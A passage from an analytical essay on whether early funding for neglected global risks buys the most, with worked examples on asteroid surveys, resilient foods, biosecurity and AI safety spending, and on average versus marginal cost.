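Some of the cost comes from writing a proof in Lean rather than finding it. In an earlier case that Epoch AI describes, an 18-page proof of another Erdős result became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the existing Lean library lacked a theorem that the paper could cite. The results therefore probably understate what Astra could do if it only had to find the argument. Bloom also chose the 68 problems for their difficulty and interest, which removed most of the easy ones, so the results are weak evidence of how difficulty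 varies across all open problems.

This had changed within two months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. To put those solutions on the same cost curve, a funder would need to know what OpenAI spent on them and on the problems it tried and failed to solve.

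## Whether the first money spent on a neglected risk buys the most

Most measurements of research output come from old, well-funded fields, so they are weak evidence of what the first few million dollars achieve in a new one. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways to do good, think early funding is unusually effective. They often support this with a formula that splits cost-effectiveness into three factors.

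### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell devised the first version around 2013, and Cotton-Barratt made it quantitative in late 2014. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses the quantitative version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, with slightly different names for the factors.

| Factor | Units |
|---|---|
| Importance | Benefit per 1% of the problem solved |
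| Tractability | % of the problem solved per 1% increase in total resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in total resources per extra dollar |

Multiplying importance, neglectedness and tractability cancels the percentages and leaves the benefit per extra dollar. Let B be the benefit of solving the whole problem and S(z) the share solved once total spending reaches z. Importance is B, neglectedness is 1/z, and tractability is z × S′(z), where S′(z) is the extra share solved by one more dollar. Their product is B × S′(z), which is the marginal return by definition. This holds for any curve S(z), including one on which returns rise with spending.

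Neglectedness alone is no guide to the value of the next dollar, because the 1/z in the neglectedness factor cancels the z in the tractability factor, z × S′(z). Neglectedness matters only if tractability stays the same as z changes. If tractability is a constant T, then S′(z) is T/z and the share solved grows as T × ln(z), so returns are logarithmic. The formula doesn't justify assuming this, though uncertainty about a problem's difficulty can.

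Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, notes that multiplying the factors gives the expected value under idealised definitions, but doubts that people use those definitions. They usually look at how much others have already spent, and the value of the next dollar then depends on the scale and shape of the returns curve, which Oesterheld thinks is hard to work out.

### Two problems of equal size

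Suppose that solving either of two problems would save a million lives. People have spent $10 million on the first and $1 billion on the second, and doubling the spending on either would solve 10% of it. Another $1 million increases spending on the first problem by 10%, which solves about 1.4% of it and saves about 13,750 lives. The same amount increases spending on the second by 0.1% and saves about 144 lives. The extra $1 million therefore saves about 95 times as many lives when spent on the first problem, and for a single extra dollar the ratio is almost exactly 100.

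80,000 Hours' scoring system leads to the same answer. A problem gets 8 points for neglectedness if annual spending on it is $10 million and 4 points if it is $1 billion, and every two points represent a factor of ten.

This result depends on the assumption that a doubling solves the same share of both problems. The next table is for the case without this assumption, where both problems follow the same curve and differ only in how far along it they are. The exponent η is from the earlier power-law formula, in which the marginal return is proportional to 1/z^η.

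| Returns | Value of a dollar at $10 million, relative to $1 billion | Share solved by a doubling at $1 billion, relative to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (η = 0) | 1 | 100 |
| η = 0.375 | 5.6 | 18 |
| η = 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 100 | 1 |

Extra money buys more when spent on the less-funded problem whenever returns diminish, but it could buy six or a hundred times as much. The square-root law that Wagner-Döbler found in the early phases of 19th-century disciplines corresponds to the third row.

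### The case for early money

People who favour neglected problems have several reasons that don't depend on the exact shape of the returns curve. The simplest is that nobody has taken the cheapest opportunities yet. 80,000 Hours gives the example of childhood immunisation, which is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already fund it so heavily that a new donor is less likely to find a good opening.

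A second reason is that early results can guide later spending, which makes them more valuable when more money will follow. If nobody has worked on a problem, it may turn out to be much easier than people think. Suppose a foundation plans to spend $100 million on work that produces 1 unit of benefit per $1 million. A $1 million study has a 10% chance of showing that a neglected risk offers 3 units per $1 million. If the foundation pays for the study and then spends the other $99 million on whichever option looks better, it can expect about 119 units instead of 100. With a budget of only $2 million, the same study would lower the expected benefit from 2 units to 1.2.

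Early work on a neglected risk can attract later funding by producing a first result or training people whom later funders can hire. Only funding that the risk wouldn't otherwise have received counts as a benefit of the early work, and that funding may be diverted from other good causes.

A problem may be neglected because most people don't care enough about it. 80,000 Hours argues that someone who values an outcome X times as much as the average person should expect to do X times as much good, by their own standards, by working on it, and thinks this applies to the interests of future generations. The argument is fairly robust because it explains why other people would leave good opportunities untaken, but it should persuade only those who share the values.

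### How much tractability can vary

Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) argues that differences in tractability are usually too small to cancel the advantage of working on a neglected problem. In his example, Amy thinks cause A is 300 times as large as cause B, and Bernard replies that A might also be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks Bernard's claim is much stronger than it sounds.

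Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would gain one percentage point per doubling, so it would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach 10%. He thinks most problems that people can solve in principle are more tractable than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and problems that easy are rare among large, neglected ones. Most problems should therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, a hundredfold range.

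The log-uniform model supports this. In the earlier example, where difficulty spanned a factor of 10,000, each doubling of spending added 7.5 percentage points. A range spanning a factor of 100 gives 15 points, and one spanning a factor of 100 million gives 3.8. For a doubling to add only one point, the range would have to span a factor of about 10^30, which is wider than any sensible belief about cost. A very low figure usually means the problem may have no solution, or that current spending is too low for another doubling to matter.

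Kwa excludes such cases by assuming that returns are logarithmic, that the problem is solvable in theory, and that somebody has a plan of attack. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because "we do not have an attack". He also excludes problems with constant returns, such as paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish.

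One commenter asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion. Kwa replied that he assumed tractability stays roughly constant as spending on one problem grows, and derived that it varies little between problems. This seems fair, but it means the hundredfold range can't be used as evidence for logarithmic returns. Commenters also discussed a student who has spent 100 hours on a hard problem without success. One thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably still above 1%. Another thought it could easily be lower if the student had tried every method they knew and couldn't learn new ones.

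The range is also easy to misuse. *ITN 201* (2025), an essay on common mistakes with the three factors, describes a project to vaccinate 100 people. An analyst redefines the problem to include 100,000 more people in a war zone whom the project can't reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold and neglectedness barely changes. If the analyst assumes that tractability can't have fallen more than a hundredfold, the project looks ten times better, although the money still goes to the same 100 people. The essay recommends defining the problem to include only what the proposed work could affect.

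### Set-up costs

The first money may also achieve very little because someone has to build the field first. Saulius Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, drew this lesson from studying the welfare of baitfish and of rodents bred as food for pet snakes. Almost nobody worked on either, which he first counted as an advantage. But a new organisation would have to gather basic knowledge, train staff who had no experienced colleagues to learn from, and interest donors in a problem they had never heard of. A donor to an established cause could fund an existing group.

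A commenter on Kwa's essay had a similar experience with adaptation to extreme heat. They couldn't find any organisations working on it, so they had nowhere to send money.

Set-up costs change the calculation. Suppose it costs $5 million to set up a field, and this produces no direct benefit. After that, total spending of z million dollars produces 100 × ln(z − 4) units of benefit, so returns diminish from then on.

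| Total spending | Benefit | Average per million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 units | 0 units |
| $5 million | 0 units | 0 units |
| $6 million | 69 units | 12 units |
| $10 million | 179 units | 18 units |
| $20 million | 277 units | 14 units |

A funder who compared marginal returns would never start, because the first dollar produces nothing, but a funder with $10 million might do very well. The average return per dollar is highest when spending is just below $10 million, or nearly twice the set-up cost. One funder with $10 million therefore achieves far more than ten funders who each put $1 million into a separate field like this one. Small funders can avoid this problem by pooling their money.

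Šimčikas considered set-up costs a minor objection, which the value of learning about a new cause could outweigh. A commenter suggested that animal charities could reuse their existing skills. Šimčikas agreed that some would transfer, such as lobbying for new laws, but thought that campaigns against companies would work badly for baitfish because the businesses involved have few customers who care about animal welfare.

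80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales, but expects this to be more common within an organisation than across a whole problem. The objection is also weaker when set-up costs are uncertain. A funder who doesn't know whether set-up will cost $100,000 or $10 million should expect some benefit even from a small grant, because averaging over the possible costs turns a sudden jump in returns into a smooth curve. This reasoning doesn't help when the funder knows that the minimum needed is large.

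Returns may also keep increasing well after set-up. Donny Feng argues that extra investment in solar energy makes panels cheaper, which speeds up adoption and encourages changes in related industries that make solar more useful. On this view, a well-known technology can be a better investment than several obscure ones. The same may be true of plant-based and cultivated meat.

### A vaccine that nobody had worked on

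When Covid-19 emerged, nobody had spent anything on developing and distributing a vaccine against it, so by the logic of 1/z the first dollar should have been extraordinarily valuable. But a commenter on Kwa's essay pointed out that going from $1 million to $2 million could not have given an appreciable chance of solving the problem, because no such sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. The log-uniform model would treat the two doublings alike if its range covered both.

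The usual reply is that early work attracts later funding. The commenter thought this argument did not apply here, because far more than $2 million would obviously follow regardless of what the early work achieved. A small grant could still have had value if it started the work sooner, since even a few days' delay was harmful.

The example depends partly on what counts as the problem. If z includes the earlier protein research behind Moderna's weekend of design work, then z was far above zero, and some of the most valuable early spending came years before the pandemic, when nobody knew which virus it would help against. People also knew in early 2020 that delivering vaccines to the world would cost at least billions, so the curve had to stay near zero until spending reached that level.

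### What other funders know

A problem may also be neglected because well-informed people judged it hopeless. If all funders had the same values and information, they would move money to the best opportunities until the marginal return was equal across the problems they funded. One problem would then receive a hundredth as much money as another only if doubling its funding did a hundredth as much good. A newcomer choosing among funded problems would learn nothing from how neglected each one was, and the problems with no funding would be the worst choices.

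Real funders are not like this. If they were, effective altruism would have little to add. The question is how much weight to give their judgement. Suppose two problems look equally promising, but one receives a hundred times as much funding, and there is an even chance that others have avoided the neglected one because it is hopeless. The next dollar spent on the neglected problem is still worth fifty times as much in expectation. The advantage disappears only if a newcomer is 99% confident that the others are right.

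But this calculation assumes logarithmic returns, which give the neglected problem a hundredfold initial advantage. If η were 0.5, the initial advantage would be tenfold, and 90% confidence would be enough to remove it. Newcomers also face selection bias, because they are most likely to pick the neglected problems whose prospects they have overestimated. They should have taken other funders' lack of interest as a warning. It helps to ask why a problem is neglected, because indifference to the people or animals affected is a more encouraging reason than a series of abandoned projects.

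### Early work on badly defined questions

Some new fields lack cheap opportunities because nobody yet knows which questions to ask. One commenter on Šimčikas's essay put AI safety in this group, arguing that papers on the subject could only inform more papers because nobody was yet building dangerous systems. People who expect logarithmic returns from such a field sometimes guess that returns may increase slightly over roughly the first $100 million spent.

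Early work on definitions can be unusually valuable if the definitions are good, because all later research relies on them. If they are bad, later researchers may spend years on the wrong questions, and the first grants will have made the field less productive. The fact that others have spent little on a risk doesn't show whether the first grants will help or harm the field.

### Counting what others have spent

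With logarithmic returns, an error in z changes the estimated value of the next dollar more than most other errors do. If the true total is ten times the estimate, the next dollar is worth a tenth as much as estimated. By contrast, a tenfold error in the upper bound on difficulty changed the earlier estimate by only about a quarter.

It is easy to confuse annual spending with z, the total spent to date, because the score that 80,000 Hours uses is based on annual spending. A field that has spent $10 million a year for fifty years has a z of $500 million, while a field in its first year at the same budget has a z of $10 million, yet both receive the same score.

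Money spent for other purposes is harder to count. Very little research aims directly at the causes of ageing, but 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on ageing probably comes from the rest of biomedicine. It therefore counts only direct spending and lowers the tractability score when other work is already solving much of the problem. This gives the right answer if the analyst makes the adjustment, but an analyst who assumes that all problems are equally tractable leaves it out.

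*ITN 201* describes the most common version of this mistake. An analyst estimates the benefit of better decisions by all important institutions, but counts only the people who say they work on "improving institutional decision-making". z then omits everyone else who makes those institutions work better. The analyst may also miss earlier attempts that failed and left little trace. The opposite error is also possible, because a new method may open up cheap opportunities in an old field, as fracking did by letting drillers reach oil and gas deposits they previously couldn't.

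### Asteroid surveys

The search for dangerous asteroids allows a rough test, because people can count the asteroids found. In 1998 NASA adopted the Spaceguard goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects more than 1 kilometre across, which could cause a global disaster if they hit Earth. For most of the next decade NASA spent about $4 million a year on the search.

By 2003, according to Universe Today, astronomers had found about 60% of an estimated 1,000 to 1,200 large objects, and about 45% had been found since NASA's efforts began. In 2011 a NASA team using the WISE space telescope estimated that 911 of 981 had been found, or 93%. The approximate figures below use the middle of the 2003 range.

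| Period | Large objects found | NASA's search budget | Cost per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2003 | 495 | $20 million | $40,000 |
| 2003–2011 | 250 | $32 million | $130,000 |

The cost per object roughly tripled, so the earlier money bought more. But the decline doesn't follow the logarithmic rule. In both periods, astronomers found about 17% of the remaining objects each year, as would happen if they kept searching the same sky for a fixed population. The two rates match this closely only for the middle of the 2003 range. As total spending doubled from $26 million to $52 million, astronomers found about 17% of all the large objects. If returns were logarithmic, the next doubling would have added another 17%, but only 7% were left. At the start, returns declined much more slowly than 1/z, because the first few million dollars hardly reduced the number still to find.

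The estimated risk fell as fewer asteroids remained undiscovered. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across will hit Earth at 1 in 6,000 in an average century, and at 1 in 120,000 in the next one, given what the surveys had found. Most of that twentyfold fall came from learning that the known asteroids were never going to hit. The surveys would have prevented a disaster only if they had found an asteroid on a collision course and people had then deflected it, and nobody tested a deflection method in space until 2022.

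Early success also led to more ambitious spending plans. NASA's *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing Search and Characterization of NEOs* (2017) says that good progress towards the Spaceguard goal motivated the agency to set up a team in 2002 to consider smaller objects. The team's report, NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), recommended finding 90% of potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 metres. It estimated that suitable search systems would cost between $236 million and $397 million, several times the cost of the whole search for large objects, but still judged the benefits to be much greater than the costs.

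In 2005 Congress told NASA to reach a similar target by 2020, but the agency missed it. Astronomers have found fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 near-Earth asteroids that large. NASA's main effort to find the rest is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will look for objects that are hard to see from the ground, including some in the direction of the Sun. NASA set its development budget at $1.2 billion in 2022, and the telescope was still in development in late October 2026.

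If NEO Surveyor finds 10,000 asteroids, each discovery will cost about $120,000, close to the cost of finding a large asteroid between 2003 and 2011. The return falls mainly because a typical new discovery threatens a region instead of the whole world. Even if the telescope removed all of the remaining risk from asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometres, it would cost over 400 times as much per unit of that risk as the first surveys did. That comparison undervalues NEO Surveyor, because its main purpose is to find smaller objects, but it shows how much of the global risk the first $50 million or so dealt with.

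The early surveys look so cheap partly because other programmes had paid their set-up costs. The most productive search of the period used telescopes and detectors that the US Air Force had developed for tracking satellites, and NASA had built WISE for general astronomy at a cost of about $320 million. If the full $320 million were counted as first-phase spending, the ratio would drop from over 400 to about 60. The true ratio lies between the two, so early spending still bought far more per dollar than later spending.

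Asteroids fit the claim unusually well, however. The largest objects are both the most dangerous and the easiest to see, so the best opportunities came first. Astronomers also knew what to look for and had instruments that could find it. The first money may not buy the most when a risk has no list of possible causes, or when work on it can't start without an expensive new institution.

### Foods for a world without harvests

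For other risks, nobody can count discoveries, so analysts have to assume a returns curve. The engineer David Denkenberger and several co-authors have done this for resilient foods, such as mushrooms grown on wood, which people could produce if a nuclear winter or a huge volcanic eruption blocked much of the sunlight crops need. Almost nobody has funded work on these foods, so they are a natural candidate for high early returns.

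*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), by Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and two colleagues, compares spending on resilient foods with spending on the safety of highly capable AI. Inputs such as the chance of nuclear war and the chance that civilisation would recover are hard to estimate, so the model draws thousands of combinations of possible values. It assumes logarithmic returns in both fields, over roughly the first few hundred million dollars for foods and the first $3 billion for AI safety.

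One version of the model used some inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. It gave a 99% chance that the next dollar does more good in resilient foods than in AI safety, and an 86% chance for the hundred-millionth dollar spent on foods. With one author's own inputs, the figures were 99% and 95%. The result reversed only when the authors set three to five of the most important inputs to pessimistic values at the same time. They warned that uncertainty about the model itself should lower confidence considerably. Denkenberger leads a charity that works on these foods, which is another reason to prefer the survey's inputs to the authors'.

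An example with invented figures shows what the curve contributes. Suppose people have spent $2 million on resilient foods, and experts agree that raising the total to $100 million would cut the expected harm by 10 percentage points.

| Assumed returns | Gain per million now | Gain per million at $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| η = 0.5 | 0.41 points | 0.06 points |
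| Logarithmic | 1.28 points | 0.026 points |

The experts' judgement about the whole programme is the same in each row. With logarithmic returns, the next million dollars is worth fifty times as much as the programme's last million, but that ratio is just $100 million divided by $2 million and isn't based on any evidence about food. If earlier research on mushrooms and emergency rations brought the true starting total to $20 million, the ratio would be five.

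A set-up cost could even put the return on the next small grant below the average. Denkenberger and colleagues think charities could keep such costs low by drawing on existing expertise. They also think donors should spend most of the money within a few years, because a catastrophe could come at any time. Other people can check these claims about food production and nuclear war, but the high value of the next dollar depends much more on the curve. A funder who could pay for the whole programme would do better to rely on the 10-point estimate, because spending the full $98 million buys the same reduction in every row of the table.

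## What the cost of a full solution says about the next dollar

Small funders rarely have an estimate of what their own grant would achieve. More often they have a cost estimate for a whole programme, such as $1 billion to remove a risk, and have to judge from it what $1 million would do. Dividing the cost of the full solution by the total benefit gives an average cost per unit of benefit, which may be far higher or lower than the cost per unit for the next dollar.

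Suppose people have spent $10 million on a risk, and experts think that raising the total to $1 billion would remove it, lowering the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points. The remaining $990 million works out to an average of $495 million per point. A funder who could lower the chance of disaster elsewhere for $100 million per point would reject this risk based on that average. But if returns are logarithmic, the next dollar spent on this risk lowers the chance of disaster at a rate of $23 million per point, so the funder should spend it here first.

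### From an average to a first step

Let C be the total spending at which the problem is solved, including the z already spent. With logarithmic returns, going from z to C brings a benefit of k × ln(C/z), where k is a constant that sets the size of the benefit. The average cost of a unit of benefit is therefore (C − z) / (k × ln(C/z)). The next dollar brings k/z, so a unit of benefit currently costs z/k at the margin. Dividing the first cost by the second gives

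average cost ÷ present marginal cost = (C/z − 1) / ln(C/z).

The ratio doesn't depend on the constant k, so a funder can calculate it without knowing how large the benefit is. The table compares this ratio with those for constant returns and for the power law with η = 0.5, under which the marginal return is inversely proportional to the square root of total spending.

| C as a multiple of z | Constant returns | η = 0.5 | Logarithmic returns |
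|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.5 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 16 | 145 |

The average cost of progress toward a full solution equals the marginal cost if returns are constant. If returns diminish, the average overstates the cost of a first step, especially for the most neglected problems.

These ratios apply only to spending increases that are small compared with z. In the example, another $10 million would double total spending and lower the risk by 0.30 points, at $33 million per point instead of the $23 million for a small increase. A $90 million grant would lower the risk by one point, which is still less than a fifth of the average cost per point for the whole programme.

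The gap is smaller if each dollar removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk, roughly as in the early asteroid searches. Risk then falls exponentially with spending. The average cost per unit of risk removed is 1.4 times that of the first small reduction when removing half of the remaining risk, 2.6 times when removing 90%, and 4.7 times when removing 99%. These ratios don't depend on past spending. Removing all of the risk would take unlimited money, so a full-solution cost means little unless the analyst also gives the share of risk removed.

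### A conversion that reverses a ranking

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues published a conversion of this kind in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021). They studied disasters that could disable electricity, and with it most industry, over a large region or the whole world. Examples include an extreme solar storm, high-altitude nuclear explosions and a coordinated cyber attack. Their programme would spend about $30 million on shortwave radios with backup power, tested instructions for making things like hand tools and animal-drawn vehicles, and government plans for moving people to food and shelter.

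They counted less than $100,000 of earlier spending and assumed logarithmic returns. Under those assumptions, the next dollar does about 50 times as much good as the average dollar in the programme, and the last dollar does about a sixth as much as the average.

The conversion reverses the result of one of their comparisons. In a version of the model that uses one author's inputs, the programme costs about $50 million. On average, a dollar spent on it does 0.2 times as much expected good as a dollar spent on AI safety after that field has received $3 billion, but the next dollar spent on the programme does 20 times as much. A funder would therefore choose AI safety over the programme as a whole, but would choose the radios and instructions when deciding where to spend the next dollar.

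This reversal depends on how much earlier work counts towards z. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that people have already spent money on less industrial farming and on designs for essential equipment, which might otherwise have cost the programme tens of millions of dollars. If $10 million of that work counted, the next dollar would be only 2.8 times as good as the average under the formula, which isn't enough to overtake AI safety. The ranking switches back once more than about $4 million of earlier work counts.

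They reply that some very cheap and valuable steps remain, such as collecting existing instructions for making farm tools and giving those instructions to governments and people with suitable radios. Such examples are better evidence of a high marginal return than the formula, because other people can check what the money would buy and whether anyone has already bought it.

### When the first money buys little

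A fixed cost reverses the inference, because the first dollars then achieve less than the average. Suppose the $1 billion programme against the 2-point risk includes a $900 million satellite system, and nothing else works until the system is complete. The average is still about $500 million per point, but a $10 million grant towards the system buys no reduction by itself. The last $100 million buys the full 2 points, at $50 million each. A small funder who treated the average as an upper limit on the cost of a first step would waste the grant unless others paid for the rest of the programme.

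Many programmes mix the two kinds of cost. The radio network proposed by Denkenberger and colleagues would cost about $5 million for ten large transmitting stations and 4,000 small receivers, which would put 80% of the world's population within a day's journey of a receiver without motor transport. The receivers are useless until at least one station can reach them, but then each one adds coverage separately. If planners put the first receivers where the most people live, returns rise sharply once a station is running and then diminish.

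So a funder should find out how much the cheapest part of a programme that would be useful on its own costs. If that part costs $50,000, the average for the whole programme probably overstates the cost of a first step. If it costs $900 million, a funder with $10 million should look for partners or another problem.

### Asteroids, emissions and geoengineering

AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) used the costs of large programmes to estimate the price of lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points between 2015 and 2100. AI Impacts wanted the figure for a later analysis of the risk from artificial superintelligence, for which it had no direct cost data.

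| Measure | Cost per year | Extinction risk removed by 2100 | Scaled cost per year for 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and deflecting asteroids | $250 million | 0.000043 points | $58 billion |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | $1.2–3.1 trillion | 0.0088 points | $1.3–3.5 trillion |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 billion | 0.0088 points | $1.1–11.4 billion |

These are annual costs that continue until 2100. Even the lowest, $1.1 billion a year, adds up to about $95 billion before discounting.

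AI Impacts warned that it had based its estimates for asteroids and climate change on complete solutions, which combine very productive early spending with less productive later spending. The figures could therefore overstate the cost of making a little more progress on a risk on which people have spent little. The ratio formula relies on the same argument, but the argument doesn't apply equally to every row of the table.

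The asteroid estimate probably errs in the opposite direction. The $250 million a year would pay for finding 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres and for a test deflection, but the benefit counted is a halving of the natural risk from objects about 10 kilometres across, which strike roughly once in 100 million years. Astronomers had already found most of the large asteroids through earlier and much cheaper surveys. AI Impacts therefore divided the cost of a later programme by a benefit that belonged mostly to an earlier one. An extra dollar in 2016 probably bought less protection against extinction than the table implies.

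The last column also scales costs in proportion, as if returns were constant. The total risk of extinction from asteroids over those 86 years is about 0.000086 points, so no amount of spending on asteroids could remove 0.01 points. AI Impacts labels the scaled figures as hypothetical and gives them only for comparison.

AI Impacts based its emissions figure on three estimates. Models collected by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change suggest that holding greenhouse gases near 500 parts per million instead of 700 would cost about 1–2% of the world's output. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman estimated that this would lower the chance of at least 6°C of warming from 11% to 1.2%. Because 6°C of warming isn't the same as extinction, AI Impacts also used a rough published estimate of a 0.01% chance that climate change has an "infinite impact", a category close to extinction.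 It assumed that the lower concentration would reduce this chance in the same proportion.

The result is an average over a very large cut in emissions. If the risk falls exponentially with spending, the average cost over a fall from 11% to 1.2% is about 2.5 times the cost of the first step. The first step would then cost between $0.5 trillion and $1.4 trillion a year for each 0.01-point reduction in risk, which is still at least 45 times the highest figure for geoengineering. The choice between emissions cuts and geoengineering therefore matters much more here than the choice between average and marginal cost.

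Another, probably larger, correction is needed because governments cut emissions mainly to prevent damage far short of extinction. AI Impacts notes that an ideal analysis would attribute only part of the cost to reducing extinction risk. If people would pay 99% of the cost to protect harvests, coasts and health, only the remaining 1% would count, and the estimate would fall a hundredfold.

Geoengineering avoids some of this problem because people mostly regard it as a last resort against severe warming. But it is also dangerous, so its net effect on extinction risk is uncertain. The first dollars would also pay for research into whether it is safe, and we can't estimate the value of that research from the running cost of a full programme.

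The range from $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion spans a factor of about 3,000. It is very weak evidence about the value of the next dollar for AI safety, however a funder corrects for diminishing returns. Some ways of lowering a risk cost nothing or even save money. AI Impacts gives the example of nuclear disarmament, which would save the money countries spend on their weapons.

### A $250 billion biosecurity programme

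The World Bank estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used this estimate in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* to calculate that a century of this protection would cost about $250 billion. They assumed that it would remove only 1% of the risk of human extinction from biological weapons, because anyone who designed a disease to kill everyone would try to make it resist medical treatment.

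Their formula is

cost per life-year saved = C / (N × L × R).

C is the $250 billion, N is the number of extinction-level events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years that such an event would destroy, and R is the 1% reduction. L is 10^16 life-years, which is what 10 billion people would live through in a million years. N is estimated by three methods, one of which uses a 2008 survey in which the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. That figure gives a cost of 12.5 cents per life-year, and the lowest estimate of the risk gives about $1,600.

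Each result is an average over the whole $250 billion. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar is better than this average, and how much better depends on what counts as earlier spending on the same problem. The US government expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, while the programme would cost about $2.5 billion a year. If all that US spending counts, the programme raises the total by less than a fifth, and the next dollar is only about 9% better than the average. If a funder counts only money aimed at extinction-level diseases, and estimates it at $100 million in total, the next dollar is about 320 times as good as the average.

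The first count suits spending on hospitals, laboratories and disease surveillance, because existing health budgets have already bought the cheapest improvements to them. The second suits spending on measures that would matter only in the worst cases, since governments may have neglected those measures.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest several such measures. One is planning for a pandemic so severe that countries would need to move a large share of their economies into fighting it. Another is a larger staff for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. The treaty's support unit then had three people and cost less than $1 million a year, compared with about $77 million for the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Spending $77 million a year for a century would cost $7.7 billion. To match the $250 billion programme's average risk reduction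 per dollar, that spending would need to remove about 0.03% of the extinction risk. That seems a modest requirement, although Millett and Snyder-Beattie didn't estimate how much a larger staff would achieve.

They point out that their main conclusion doesn't depend on the $250 billion figure. A cheaper programme with the same effects would lower the cost of preventing small attacks and extinction alike, so preventing extinction would still look at least 100 times more cost-effective. This is right as long as the cheaper programme reduces every kind of threat in the same proportions as the original. A police unit that watched for lone attackers, for example, might do much more against small attacks than against a state's weapons laboratory.

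In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts the programme's cost but disputes its benefit. Disease is only one of the things that could end humanity, and many people who worry about extinction put the total risk at around 20% a century. If it stayed that high, humanity could expect to survive for about 500 more years instead of a million, so preventing one extinction would save about 1/2,000 as many life-years. At the 2% risk figure, the cost per life-year would then rise from 12.5 cents to $250. Thorstad compares such results with global health charities, which he thinks can save a life-year for about $100.

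The $250 figure assumes that the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century, the only one its budget covers. If the programme somehow lowered that risk by 1% in every future century as well, the cost would be $50. Thorstad also objects to the assumption of a steady population of 10 billion, because most demographers expect the population to start falling within about a century, perhaps permanently.

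The $250 figure is weak because it assumes that the total risk is certain to stay at 20%. If there is a 10% chance that people bring the risk close to zero after this century, humanity has a 10% chance of a very long future, and the cost falls to about $1.25 per life-year. The cost would be 12.5 cents only if the risk were almost certain to fall, but a funder who is unsure should still end up much closer to that figure than to $250, because the long futures contain nearly all the life-years at stake.

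These objections change the value of a given reduction in risk by the same factor for the first dollar and the last, so they don't affect whether the average misstates the cost of a first step. A funder could accept all of them and still think that the first few million dollars spent on worst-case planning would buy far more protection per dollar than the programme does on average.

### A US programme against catastrophes

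In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley avoid the dispute about distant generations by valuing only American lives saved in the near future. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would each kill at least 5 billion people. They list measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years, and judge that together these would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

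If everyone in the world faced the same risk, at least five in nine Americans would die in such a catastrophe. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies put a money value on each life saved when they assess safety rules, and the lowest value Shulman and Thornley take from them is $7 million. At that value, the reduction is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years' discounting at 7% a year. The programme would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.062 points.

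This is an average, which helps the government decide whether to fund the whole programme or none of it. But the whole programme can be worth its cost even if some parts are not. If the last $100 billion accounted for 5% of the reduction, it would produce about $32 billion in benefits, and the government would do better to spend only the first $300 billion.

The listed costs differ widely between risks. They add up to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for pandemics. That includes about $176 billion to continue a biodefence budget proposed by the Biden administration, and $122 billion for a network that would check water across the country for traces of new diseases. Nuclear measures and AI safety get about $10 billion each. Yet the risk estimates that Shulman and Thornley borrow from Ord are 10% for AI over the next century, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics.

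Suppose each set of measures removed the same fraction of its own risk. The AI measures would then cost about $180 billion per percentage point and the pandemic measures about $18 trillion. The fractions are unlikely to be equal, since nobody has shown that $10 billion would reduce AI risk by the same fraction as $300 billion would reduce pandemic risk. Still, the example shows that the programme's average of $4 trillion per point is a poor guide to the cost per point of any single item.

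At $18 trillion per point, the pandemic measures would fail the test if their only benefit was to prevent catastrophes with billions of deaths. But Shulman and Thornley also count the benefit of making smaller pandemics less likely. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. As with emissions, the smaller disasters could justify most of the spending, and protection against the largest one would come at little extra cost.

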